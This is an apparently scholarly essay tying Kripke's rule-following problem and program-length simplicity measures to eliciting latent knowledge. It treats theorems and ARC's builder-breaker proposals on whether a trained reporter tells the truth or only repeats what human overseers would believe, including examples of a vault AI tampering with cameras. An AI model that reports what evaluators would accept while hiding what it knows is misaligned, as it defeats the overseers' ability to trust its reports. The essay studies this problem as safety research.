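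Philosophers also dispute what Lewis believed. Schwarz argues that Lewis used naturalness mainly to interpret thoughts, that it affected the meanings of words only indirectly, and that he could have dropped it without great damage. On this reading, a reporter's "yes" gets its meaning from the conventions of the people who use the word. The naturalness of truth would matter for interpreting the reporter only if the reporter had something like beliefs and desires.

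### Shaw's most uniform continuation

In his 2023 book *Wittgenstein on Rules*, Shaw defends a version of the naive reply that relies on regularity and uniformity in their everyday senses rather than on physics. He starts from a core of answers that someone has given in what are, by ordinary criteria, good circumstances for doing arithmetic. The core might end with 55 + 56 = 111 and 56 + 56 = 112. One continuation gives 57 + 56 = 113 and 57 + 57 = 114, while another gives 5 for both. Anyone can see that the second starts doing something different at 57. Shaw holds that the person means addition because addition is the most uniform continuation of the core.

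His view also excludes the size hybrid, because a reporter that switches from truth to belief at N objects starts doing something different there. But suppose the core is the reporter's training answers and the next scene is a tampered one. Every earlier answer matched both what was on the pedestal and what the watchers thought. The reporter therefore goes on as before whether it prints "no", which matches the pedestal, or "yes", which matches the watchers' belief. Neither continuation has a visible break like the one at 57.

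The choice of the core doesn't settle which function the reporter has learned. If good circumstances are good light and a rested labeler, the core includes the 20 answers about replicas, and reporting the labeler's belief continues it more uniformly. A developer could exclude those answers because the labels were false, but she would then be assuming that truth is the standard for a good answer, which is the point in question.

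In *Nordic Wittgenstein Review Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules* (Bangu, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), Oskari Kuusela objects to Shaw's book that what counts as doing the same depends on the rule, so sameness can't determine the rule. He cites Wittgenstein's pupil, who is told to keep adding 2, writes 1000, 1004, 1008, and insists he went on in the same way. Shaw can reply that nearly everyone else sees a break in that series. He couldn't say this about the vault, because two sensible people could look at the training answers and disagree about which answer in the tampered scene would be more of the same. Kuusela's objection therefore seems stronger when applied to the reporter than to arithmetic.

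Hannah Ginsborg imagines a skeptic who grants that addition is the most uniform continuation, but asks how the woman knows she didn't mean the most "quuniform" one, which is uniform below 57 and gives 5 from there on. Ginsborg accepts that this misses Shaw's target if the only question is what makes it true that the woman meant addition. But she thinks the skeptic is challenging the woman's confidence that she ought to say 125, and that Shaw can't set this challenge aside.

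Shaw replies that if meaning consists in the relation he describes, the woman needs to know only that her past answers were sums and that addition continues them most regularly. Doubting the first would mean doubting memory, and doubting the second would be like doubting elementary mathematics. He adds that evidence about the past could change her mind. If she learned that a brain injury had made her confuse "+" with "×", and that her old answers were really products, she would naturally conclude that she had meant multiplication and that the answer in keeping with her past meaning was 3,876.

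Developers can keep every training answer on file, which is better than relying on memory. But Shaw's case works because products and sums are different numbers. The reporter's training answers would fit both rules, except where people labelled them wrongly.

### Whether a network has to know what it means

Kripke and Wright raise a different problem for appeals to simplicity. The woman knows straight away that 125 fits what she means by "plus". Wright (2001) stresses that she doesn't work this out by looking back over her past uses and inferring what best explains them. Yet she would apparently have to do something like that if the simplest hypothesis about her past use fixed her meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the point to Lewis's appeal to naturalness. Other people normally accept what a speaker says about her own meaning unless they have a special reason for doubt,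 and it is hard to see why they should if objective facts about naturalness determine what she means.

In the symposium, Miller presses the point against Shaw as a dilemma. People make judgments about meaning with authority and without inference, although later behavior can show these judgments to be false. If judgments about uniformity have the same puzzling combination of features, Shaw has only moved the puzzle. If they lack it, their connection to meaning as people ordinarily understand it is unclear.

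Shaw answers with the example of a child who has mastered the word "even". The child writes 66 after 64 without consulting anything. She then learns to say "as I mean 'even', 66 counts", and part of learning this is saying it of the same numbers she already calls "even". Her statements about her own meaning are reliable because this new disposition is tied to the old one, although she has inferred nothing.

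The objection from self-knowledge has little force for a reporter. The reporter's owners want to know which rule it follows, and they don't mind having to infer the answer. They also wouldn't treat what it prints about itself as specially authoritative. If they ask whether it reports the truth, a direct translator would print "yes", and so would a human simulator if people trust it, because it prints whatever they would believe.

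Shaw's account suggests how a network could acquire the kind of self-knowledge he describes. Developers could train it to print "as I use 'diamond', this counts" in exactly the scenes where it prints "yes" to the question about the diamond. A human simulator could learn to do this perfectly, so the training would not make its owners any safer.

Miller argues that facts can go further beyond our evidence in some subjects than in others. It is odd to suppose that a joke is funny in a way nobody could ever detect, but much less odd to suppose that physics contains undetectable facts. The function a network computes seems closer to the physics case. The objection could still apply, though, because the human simulator's rule refers to the labelers' beliefs, and people ordinarily have authority about what they believe.

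### What naturalness leaves to training

Even if Lewis is right, his principle is not evidence about which reporter training will produce. He regards it as part of what it is to have content, not as a psychological discovery that people mostly think about natural properties or a bet that interpreters should make without evidence. An auditor who cites Lewis as her reason to expect a "no" in the tampered scene has mistaken a claim about what content is for evidence about what the reporter has learned.

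Her expectation depends on simplicity's causal role, for which the thing that has to be simple may be the network itself rather than the phrase that describes its function. A direct translator needs machinery to connect the predictor's variables with human words, while a human simulator needs machinery to work out what a person would make of a video. The phrases "what is true" and "what a human would believe" are both short, but their length doesn't show how many weights the machinery would take. Developers could deliberately give simplicity a causal role by adding a complexity penalty to the loss, as Christiano and colleagues considered doing. That would favor the direct translator only if its machinery were simpler than the human simulator's by the penalty's measure.

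## What has been proved about finite training data and simplicity

Suppose a reporter can receive only ten yes-or-no questions, and seven of them appear in its training data. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to answer all ten. A reporter that fits the training data perfectly has fixed answers to those seven but could give any answers to the other three, so 2^3 = 8 functions fit.

Suppose the three remaining questions ask whether the diamond is there in three tampered scenes. The direct translator answers no to all three, and the human simulator answers yes to all three. The other six functions are hybrids that give the true answer in one or two of the scenes. For each scene, four of the eight functions answer yes and four answer no, so an auditor who considers the eight equally likely has learned nothing about tampered scenes from the training data. Even if she had correct labels for two of the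 scenes, two functions would still fit, and they would disagree on the third.

Far more functions fit a real reporter's training data. With about 10^470 possible inputs, a billion labels would hardly reduce their number. Every learning method therefore needs what Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, calls inductive biases, which are restrictive assumptions that help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

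The count doesn't show that the human simulator is likely, because it doesn't measure which functions training tends to produce. It also doesn't support Kripke's skeptic, because the weights still determine which of the eight functions the network computes.

### Learning in the limit

Some learning problems that no finite amount of data can settle become solvable if the data never stop arriving. In the theory of learning in the limit, a learner succeeds if her guess is eventually right and never changes again, even if she doesn't know when she has reached that point.

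Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a reporter tells the truth in every scene, and she can check the scenes one at a time. She guesses that it does until she finds a false answer, and from then on she guesses that it doesn't. Her guess will eventually be right either way, and she will change it at most once. She could treat "plus" similarly, assuming that the woman is adding until the woman gives 5 as the answer to some large sum.

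Barman and colleagues conclude that this doesn't answer Kripke, because the method requires words to keep a constant meaning while the learner checks more and more cases, which the skeptic disputes. They also cite a theorem that the method fails for learners that treat different continuations beyond their training data as about equally probable, much as the auditor gave the eight functions equal weight.

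The method works only if the auditor eventually checks a scene where the reporter is wrong. If nobody can recognize the tampered scenes, the human simulator will pass every check she makes, and she will never stop guessing that it reports the truth.

### Truthful and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove their results about reporters. Such a diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable affects another. Some nodes stand for facts about the world, some for an agent's decisions, and some for the score that training is meant to raise. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent can use that variable's value when it decides.

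A diagram of the vault would have an arrow from the diamond's presence to the video, and arrows from the video to the reporter's answer and the labeler's judgment. The answer and the judgment would each have an arrow to the score, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. No arrow would run directly from the diamond's presence to the score, because the developers can't observe the diamond. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, the diamond's presence is latent for the developers.

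A training strategy consists of a training algorithm, a way of collecting data, and a score that depends only on what the developers can observe. It produces an agent, which has a way of answering under every change in the environment, such as a jammed wind gauge at a weather station. An agent is robustly capable if its answers earn the highest expected score under every such change.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish the true diagram of the environment from the agent's subjective model of it, and define three kinds of answer:

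- A truthful answer gives the actual value of the variable in the question.
- An honest answer gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model and observations.
- An evaluation simulator's answer gives the evaluator's best guess. This is the human simulator's answer, except that the evaluator need not be human.

A person can be honest without being truthful. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, he will sometimes honestly make a false call. Another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes, so he ignores their correct reports and makes honest mistakes that he could have avoided.

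Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent is sufficiently capable and its observations are enough to determine the answer, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. They use a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which implies that an agent that scores high enough under all changes must have an accurate causal model. The result doesn't cover a perfect replica of the diamond, because no agent could tell the two apart.

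### When the evaluator's mistakes are predictable

Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistake learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator.

The proof compares expected scores. In an example scene, a good replica is on the pedestal. Given everything the reporter receives, the diamond is gone with probability 0.9, but the labeler will write "yes" with probability 0.95. Answering "yes" therefore has an expected score of 0.95, and answering "no" has 0.05. A robustly capable reporter gets the highest expected score, so it answers "yes". But by the earlier result its model is accurate, so its best guess is that the diamond is gone, and its answer is dishonest.

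Random mistakes don't have this effect. If a labeler writes the wrong word in a random 2% of scenes, the true answer is still her most likely label in each scene, so a truthful reporter has an expected score of 0.98 and no other reporter can do better. The 20 wrong labels among the earlier 1,000 are more dangerous because they all came from good replicas, which the predictor may be able to recognize.

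The theorem applies only to a reporter with the best possible score, which training often doesn't reach. A reporter that told the truth about all 20 replicas would still match 980 labels, and developers might get such a reporter if they stopped training early or also penalized something else. The proof also covers only the kinds of scene that occur in training. A hybrid that copied the labelers' mistakes about replicas but reported the truth in unfamiliar scenes would get the same training score as a pure simulator.

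The theorem covers almost all environments that meet three conditions: the agent makes one decision and receives one score, the best way of answering depends on the environment's probabilities, and the answer affects nothing except the score. The last condition fails once a guard acts on the reporter's answers, because the answers then affect what happens in the vault.

### When the labels are flawless

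In the main theorem of Friedl and colleagues, the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two scores. One rewards the answer most likely to be true, and the other rewards agreement with the evaluator. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same ways of answering are best by both scores there. An agent that does as well as possible by the second score in every environment, including new ones, therefore also does as well as possible by the first score in training. This means an indifferent strategy may produce that agent, even though it repeats the evaluator's mistakes in environments where the evaluator makes them.

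In the example with ten questions, the theorem means that the human simulator is one of the eight functions that fit. It doesn't give the probability that training will produce the simulator. By the same reasoning, an indifferent strategy may produce an honest agent, but the developers can't be certain that it will.

According to Friedl and colleagues' summary of the result, no strategy based on feedback that "depends only on agent behaviour" is certain to produce an honest agent. But the theorem requires a different condition, indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either of them. The loss of the reporter with two weights, for example, depended only on its answers, but anyone who knew its starting weights and when training would stop could work out which function it would learn. For developers who knew both, the strategy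 wouldn't be indifferent, although they would be using the same training method as developers who didn't know the starting weights.

Developers could avoid the theorem's conclusion in at least two ways. They could find or add a preference for some kinds of network, such as simple ones, or they could look inside networks and reject those that model the evaluator. Either approach breaks the indifference if it treats honest agents and simulators differently. The theorem doesn't show whether either approach would favor the honest agents.

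The framework also assumes, contrary to the skeptic, that each agent has a definite subjective model, with a definite probability for each value of each variable. The agent and the developers share the same variables, and every question refers unambiguously to one of them. We therefore can't use the theorem to answer the skeptic's question about what a variable stands for, because its definition of honesty already assumes an answer. Friedl and colleagues explicitly set aside problems of reference and mismatched concepts. Their theorem is about what training can guarantee, so it isn't evidence that there is no fact about what a reporter has learned.

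### Results with stronger assumptions

Behavior can still narrow down the possibilities. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent acts on a model of the world, and derives bounds on what it will do in environments where nobody has observed it. According to Friedl and colleagues, these bounds cover only agents whose goals stay statistically correlated with the intended goal in new environments. To apply the bounds to a human simulator, an owner would first have to show that its goal stays correlated in this way, even though its answers differ from the truth in every tampered scene.

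Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, prove a more optimistic result about the related problem of inferring what people value from their feedback when they misjudge what they see. They propose treating the feedback as a response to what the person believed was happening.

For example, suppose a vault owner gives a scene 10 points if the diamond is there and 3 if a painting is there, but never tells anyone these values. If she always believes that both are there or both are gone, her scores are 13 and 0, which fit any two values that add up to 13. If she also scores a scene where she believes only the diamond is there, her score of 10 determines both values. Later a thief takes the diamond and fools the camera, and she gives the scene 13. A developer who knows what she believed can assign the 13 to a scene with both objects and work out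 that the actual scene is worth 3.

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. But their basic theorem assumes that the developer knows both what the person believes and which features are really present. In the vault, a developer who knew which features were present wouldn't need a reporter. Lang and Forré then relax the requirement for an exact model of people's beliefs, and suggest using large pretrained networks to build a less exact one.

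### Measuring simplicity by program length

Developers who want to favor simple functions among those that fit the training data equally well need a measure of simplicity. One measure is the Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), which is the length, usually counted in bits, of the shortest program that computes f, as *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains. No algorithm can find K(f) for every function, but people can search for a limited time and use the shortest program they find.

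The shortest program depends on the programming language. A theorem that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently in the 1960s limits how much difference this makes. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that

> |K_A(f) − K_B(f)| ≤ c, for every function f

This is the invariance theorem. The constant depends on the two languages, but not on f.

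Muhlstein (2020) gives a short proof in *The Relativity of Induction*. An interpreter for language B, written in language A, can run any B program. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for f gives an A program for f that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, so c need not be larger than the length of the longer interpreter.

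Suppose the longer interpreter takes 10,000 bits. If a function's shortest program is ten million bits long in one language, switching languages changes its length by at most 0.1%. But if the shortest program is only 100 bits long in one language, it might be 10,100 bits long in the other. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), the constant for Lisp and Python may be large, but it becomes irrelevant for long enough strings. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the dependence on the choice of machine "a fundamental problem" for short sequences.

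### A language with quus built in

A 1955 argument by the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows how much the choice of language can matter. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "All emeralds are grue", but only to people whose language has a basic word for green. Someone who starts with the words "grue" and "bleen" (defined like "grue" but with the two colors exchanged) would instead have to mention observation to define "green".

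*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) compares this to a programming language that lacks multiplication but has a built-in function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. The language can still express multiplication as xy = (F(x, y) + F(x, x) − 33x + y)/2, but multiplication then looks like the contrived function.

The same trick works for Kripke's example. The complement of quus, called co-quus here, gives 5 when both numbers are below 57 and their sum otherwise. Language P has "plus" built in, while language Q has "quus" and "co-quus". For comparing lengths, each word, number, variable or comparison sign counts as 8 bits.

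| Function | Program in language P | Length | Program in language Q | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plus | x plus y | 24 bits | if x < 57 and y < 57 then x quus y else x co-quus y | 128 bits |
| Quus | if x < 57 and y < 57 then x plus y else 5 | 112 bits | x quus y | 24 bits |

The longer entries may not be the shortest possible programs for their functions. A programmer using Q might define plus by counting upward. But no such program would be as short as the single built-in operation, so quus would still come first in Q.

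The reversal matters a great deal if program length determines probability. The best-known prior of this kind, the Solomonoff prior, gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n). Both languages are consistent with every sum the woman has done, but counting only the programs in the table, plus is about 3 × 10^26 times as probable as quus under P, and quus is about 2 × 10^31 times as probable as plus under Q.

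This is compatible with the invariance theorem, because changing from P to Q changes each length by no more than 104 bits. The theorem limits how much each function's complexity can change, but one function's complexity can rise while another's falls, so the difference between them can change by as much as 2c. A function that is simpler than another by more than 2c in one language must also be simpler in the other. Here the original difference was only 88 bits and 2c is at least 208, so the theorem allows the order to reverse.

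Muhlstein proves that for any finite set of hypotheses that fit finite data, and any ordering of them, some general-purpose language puts their description lengths in that order. The eight functions that fit the seven training answers have 40,320 possible orderings, so there is a language for each.

### Which languages are reasonable?

A natural reply is that nobody would use language Q. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) acknowledges that for any string, however complicated, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1, but dismisses this as a "philosophical nuisance" because such a machine would have to be absurdly biased toward that string. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices of machine to give complexity estimates that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands.

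This reply is sensible for most purposes, since it is hard to believe Q is as good a language for arithmetic as P. But it relies on a prior judgment about which languages are natural, so it brings back the dispute over Lewis's natural properties. A few hundred bits can also be decisive, because a difference of 100 bits makes one function about 10^30 times as probable as another under the Solomonoff prior. Nobody knows whether a direct translator and a human simulator differ by more than 100 bits in either direction.

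Another reply is that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) explains that all Solomonoff priors almost surely converge on the same predictions in the long run. But the theorem doesn't limit how much data this takes, so two of these priors can still disagree about the next case after any finite number of green emeralds, or of correct sums below 57.

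Nobody can compute a Solomonoff prior exactly, either, and Neth argues that computable approximations need not converge. He relies on an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor of 0s and 1s, there is a computable sequence whose next digit is 0 whenever the predictor gives 1 a probability of at least one half, and 1 otherwise. The predictor never does better than guessing on this sequence. Different predictors can fail on different sequences, so the predictions of two approximations may differ forever.

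How simple a function is also depends on how scenes are written down. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) points out that the invariance theorem only moves the arbitrary choice from the language to the encoding, and that different encodings of words such as "all" and "most" can change which of them counts as simpler. In the vault, a program that finds the diamond could be very short if the scene is written as a list of objects, but would be much longer if it is written as a list of atoms.

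A reporter's developers, however, don't have to decide in the abstract which language is best, because the layout of the network, the format of the predictor's state and the training procedure already favor some functions over others. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 experiment in which Mingard and colleagues chose a network's weights at random and recorded which functions it computed. Functions that a standard compression method could describe briefly came up far more often. Sterkenburg considers this an interesting discovery about a particular bias, but not evidence that networks approximate a universal standard of simplicity, since any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's if one chooses a suitable machine.

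Whether a bias like this one favors the direct translator or the human simulator may depend on how the predictor represents the vault.

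## Worst-case tests of simplicity and speed priors

Developers who want a direct translator could add a penalty for long or slow reporters to the training loss, and hope that the human simulator is longer or slower. Christiano and colleagues examined several such penalties in 2021. They wanted one that would work however the predictor represented the vault, so they tested each penalty by trying to imagine a predictor for which it would select the human simulator.

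### A game between a builder and a breaker

The worst-case test is a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training, and the breaker describes a possible world, including how the predictor works inside and how people there reason. The builder says what the direct translator would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training would produce instead. The builder can then argue that the breaker's world is inconsistent or that training would produce the direct translator. If that argument fails, the builder needs a new proposal.

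The breaker's world may be very unlikely, as long as it is logically consistent and physically possible. Christiano and colleagues set this standard because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI systems could fail soon afterward, with little time left to replace it. If the breaker wins under this standard, the penalty is not guaranteed to work, but it might still work for every predictor that anyone actually builds.

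Christiano and colleagues exclude counterexamples they consider too contrived, such as a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it prints "banana". This is quus with a date in place of 57, and they expect realistic penalties to eliminate it. They are less hopeful about the human simulator, which has no arbitrary exception for a penalty to remove.

In each proposal, training minimizes a sum:

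> answering loss + λ × penalty

The developers choose the number λ, which sets how heavily the penalty counts. Christiano and colleagues assume that the labels contain no errors. Both reporters then have the same answering loss, so training produces whichever has the lower penalty.

### Penalizing complexity

A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, including what they think diamonds, cameras and thieves are and how these affect each other. A direct translator needs only a dictionary that maps human concepts to the predictor's state. The dictionary should be shorter than the model, especially if the developers train a separate reporter for a single question. A direct translator would then need entries for only a few words, while a human simulator might still need most of its model of human reasoning.

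The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The simulator's length depends on the people it imitates, so it stays the same, but the dictionary may have to grow. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room when the predictor represents the room in terms of low-level physics. The dictionary might have to connect people with rigid bodies, rigid bodies with molecules, molecules with atoms, and atoms with fields.

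Suppose the simulator takes 10,000 bits regardless of the predictor, and the translator takes 1,500 bits for each layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and ours. With six layers, the translator takes 9,000 bits and has the lower penalty. With seven, it takes 10,500 bits, and the simulator has the lower penalty. Under the Solomonoff prior, the seventh layer changes the translator from 2^1000 times as probable as the simulator to 2^500 times less probable. The figures are invented, and a different programming language would change them. But if the simulator's length is fixed and the translator's keeps growing with each layer, the translator must eventually become longer.

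Christiano and colleagues concede that the layers of physics can't go on forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. They think other mismatches between the predictor's concepts and ours could have the same effect. Existing networks already look complicated enough inside that translating their workings might take a long program.

They also give a version in which every step is explicit. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells are dead at the next step. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. They explain the counts by supposing that there are objects, such as a kind that has five live cells and moves diagonally.

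The predictor tracks cells. To report that an object is at some location, the direct translator must include a description of the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object, and the length of this description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs only people's theory of how objects behave, which Christiano and colleagues assume grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the descriptions of their patterns are longer than the whole theory.

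In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for better proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 entries and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, worth $274,000 in all. One group of winners suggested training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors, and penalizing only the difference between each reporter and the next. In the example above, going from six layers to seven would add 1,500 bits to the dictionary, while building a simulator from scratch would take 10,000. The penalty would therefore favor keeping the translator when the seventh layer was added, and whenever a later layer was added on its own.

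ARC's counterexample is a predictor that starts to predict in a fundamentally new way. For example, it might first reason about moving objects in the Game of Life, then start tracking cells as well and average the two predictions. The reporter now needs a second dictionary all at once. If this dictionary spans eight layers, it takes 12,000 bits, and adding a simulator for the new part takes fewer. The result is a hybrid that translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates human belief for the rest. Unlike the size hybrid, it changes its behavior at a boundary inside the predictor, so someone who only watched the scenes might never notice the boundary.

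### Penalizing computation time

A human simulator must work through the human web of beliefs to answer a single question, while a direct translator can look up something the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing the time a reporter takes.

Looking things up takes time, though. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, the direct translator may have to read a great many of them to answer a question about the diamond. If the simulator's running time were fixed, the simulator would eventually be faster, just as it eventually became shorter. But its running time may grow, because finding the best explanation of a video is hard, and a simulator that has to match careful labels can keep improving by searching for longer. The direct translator uses the results of the predictor's search without repeating it, an advantage that may grow as predictors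 improve.

The breaker replies that the training scenes might be too easy for this to matter. Suppose the translator always takes 10 million steps, while the simulator takes 1 million in an ordinary scene and a billion in one that is hard to explain. The translator is then faster on average only if more than about 0.9% of the training scenes are hard.

The developers also need scenes that the predictor has understood and that someone can label correctly, perhaps because she staged them, but that a simulator can explain only after a long search. A scene with an encrypted message that the predictor can't decode doesn't help, because the direct translator does no better on it than the simulator. Even with suitable scenes, a shortcut may let the simulator recognize the particular tricks in the training data. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever dataset that would give the translator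 a large enough advantage, and they considered this more hopeful than their other results.

They thought that checks across many scenes might increase the advantage. In one example, a harmless-looking action helps the vault's AI tamper with the camera, but people don't know this. The AI tampers in 49% of scenes with this action and stops the thief in 1%, so the diamond looks safe in about half of them. People who see the diamond in place consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely. A simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of the scenes and a safe diamond in another 25%, but both together in only 0.5%. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together in about 6%. The developers could penalize this odd correlation, which the direct translator's reports don't show.

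A bad reporter could avoid the penalty by adjusting its answers, but it would first have to work out where people's expectations go wrong. Running a huge predictor many times to find out would be slow. Christiano and colleagues note that a model only twice the size of the human model might reveal the same errors with a tiny fraction of the computation. They describe their argument against such checks as far from watertight.

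### Lookup tables

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, was more skeptical in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). He pointed out that a strong enough penalty on computation time yields a reporter that has memorized its training data. A search that halves a sorted table at each step can find any of 1,000 labeled scenes in about ten comparisons. The table contains no tampered scenes, so it gives no useful answer for them.

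To avoid this, the developers must also penalize length. If each scene is 100 tokens from a list of 50,000, it takes about 1,560 bits to store, and the whole table takes about 1.56 million bits, which makes it far longer than either of the other reporters. But a length penalty could again favor the simulator, because the translator may be longer.

The next table adds time to the earlier example. Every million steps counts as much as one bit of length. The developers have collected only hard scenes, so the simulator averages a billion steps and the translator 10 million.

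| Layers of abstraction | Translator, length only | Simulator, length only | Translator, length and time | Simulator, length and time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 9,010 | 11,000 |
| 7 | 10,500 | 10,000 | 10,510 | 11,000 |
| 8 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 12,010 | 11,000 |

Counting running time makes the prior select the translator at seven layers but not at eight. The developers could give time more weight so that the reversal happens at more layers, but only up to a point. At one bit for every five steps, the translator's running time alone adds 2 million bits to its total, and the lookup table's total is lower. Hubinger concludes that adding a speed term helps but doesn't solve the problem as long as the translator might be arbitrarily more complex than the simulator.

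Hubinger's most hopeful suggestion is to count logic gates. Any computation with inputs of a fixed size can run on a circuit of gates, each combining a few bits into one. The number of gates measures how much work the circuit does and is also a kind of description length, so the developers don't have to choose a λ to weigh speed against simplicity. Hubinger knows of no reason why this balance would favor the direct translator, and no strong reason why it wouldn't.

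A commenter on his post disputed the claim about lookup tables in the case of a speed prior that counts only the longest chain of gates between input and output. A table with n rows needs a chain of roughly log n gates to find the right row. A function that copies the last bit of its input doesn't need this search, so computing it directly is faster than using a table. The reply was that realistic tasks need longer chains than a table does. Another variant would also count the time signals take to travel along wires, which is longer in a giant table because the table takes up more space.

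Speed priors can also favor a quus-like function that involves no memorization. Hubinger imagines training a network to predict how balls bounce in a box, on data in which most balls collide only with their neighbors. With 1,000 balls, checking every pair takes 499,500 comparisons, while checking each ball against six neighbors takes at most 6,000. The faster network fits the training data but makes errors once the balls start to mix. A simplicity prior would favor the general rule, because "check every pair" is a shorter instruction than "check only pairs that started out close together".

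Another difficulty arises if the reporter itself searches for a way to answer. A search is usually faster if it stops at the first method that works instead of looking for the fastest one. Simple methods are easy to specify and therefore easy to find, so a fast reporter might contain a search that favors simplicity. The speed penalty would then apply to the reporter as a whole, but the search's bias toward simplicity would determine how it answered. Hubinger notes that simplicity priors may have a similar problem.

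### Penalizing dependence on the finished video

A predictor computes its variables in some order, ending with the predicted video. The human simulator needs the video, while the direct translator can read variables computed earlier. Christiano and colleagues proposed penalizing the computation needed to produce whatever the reporter reads.

For example, suppose a robber puts up a fake screen, steals the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. The predictor needs 70 units of computation to work out the theft and 100 to work out the whole video. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator can answer "no" after 70 units. The simulator has to continue to 100, since people will notice the theft only when the screen rips. The penalty also has to include the reporter's own computation, because otherwise a reporter could read the predictor's first few inputs and redo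 all its work without penalty.

This defeats the plain human simulator, but not the either-or hybrid, which outputs "yes" if the diamond will be there or people will believe that it is. The hybrid can stop as soon as it finds an argument for either half. The breaker describes a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. The predictor infers the tampering after 40 units. By then it is clear that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be stolen. The hybrid can therefore output "yes" after 40 units, while the direct translator needs 70.

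In the training scenes, people's beliefs are true, so the hybrid's shortcut never produces a wrong answer. If the shortcut saves any computation there, the hybrid has the lower penalty.

Several contest entries tried to use the same difference between the reporters in other ways. One proposed letting the reporter read only a small fixed set of the predictor's variables for each question. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences in some internal language, so a fact about the diamond could appear anywhere on the list. A reporter limited to a fixed part of the list might never read that fact. If the reporter can choose which parts to read, it can again stop as soon as it has enough information to predict what people will believe.

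Another idea was to train many reporters, each with a random subset of the variables, and hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. That fails if the simulator needs far fewer variables than the translator, because almost every subset large enough for the translator may then be large enough for the simulator too.

### The circuit distillation prior

Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on details of one predictor, while a human simulator needs little more than the video. The hybrid that memorizes its own predictor evades this penalty, and a simulator can evade it even more easily by memorizing only the predictor's size.

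The circuit distillation prior, from March 2022, corrects this penalty by giving a reporter credit for how much it reveals about the predictor. Someone with the direct translator could reconstruct much of the predictor, because the translator works only if the predictor stores its knowledge in the right places. The human simulator reveals only that the predictor contains a model of people.

The prior measures everything in gates. It first requires a reporter to fit the training answers and pass a consistency check. The cost of a reporter that does so is roughly

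> gates in the reporter + gates in the actual predictor − gates in the smallest predictor with which the reporter still gives the right training answers

Suppose the actual predictor has 100 gates, 20 of which model people and 80 of which model everything else. The human simulator also has 100 gates. It uses the predictor's 20-gate model of people and does the rest of the computation itself, so it would work with a predictor that had only those 20 gates. The direct translator looks up answers that the predictor has already computed, so it needs all 100 of the predictor's gates.

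| Reporter | Gates in the reporter | Smallest predictor that works | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human simulator | 100 | 20 | 180 |
| Direct translator with 150 gates | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Direct translator with 200 gates | 200 | 100 | 200 |

If only the reporter's own gates counted, the simulator would beat both translators. Under the new prior, the translator with 150 gates wins and the one with 200 still loses. In general, the direct translator wins if

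> gates in the translator < gates in the simulator + gates in the predictor's non-human part

In the example the limit is 100 + 80 = 180.

Memorizing the predictor no longer helps the simulator. If the simulator checks 30 of the predictor's gates against a stored list, the smallest predictor that works with it grows from 20 gates to 50, which lowers the penalty by 30. But the list adds 30 gates to the simulator, and running the check adds a few more. Memorizing the predictor's size doesn't help either. The formula above approximates the probability of the actual predictor among all those that work with the reporter, and a huge number of predictors have exactly 100 gates, so knowing the size hardly narrows them down.

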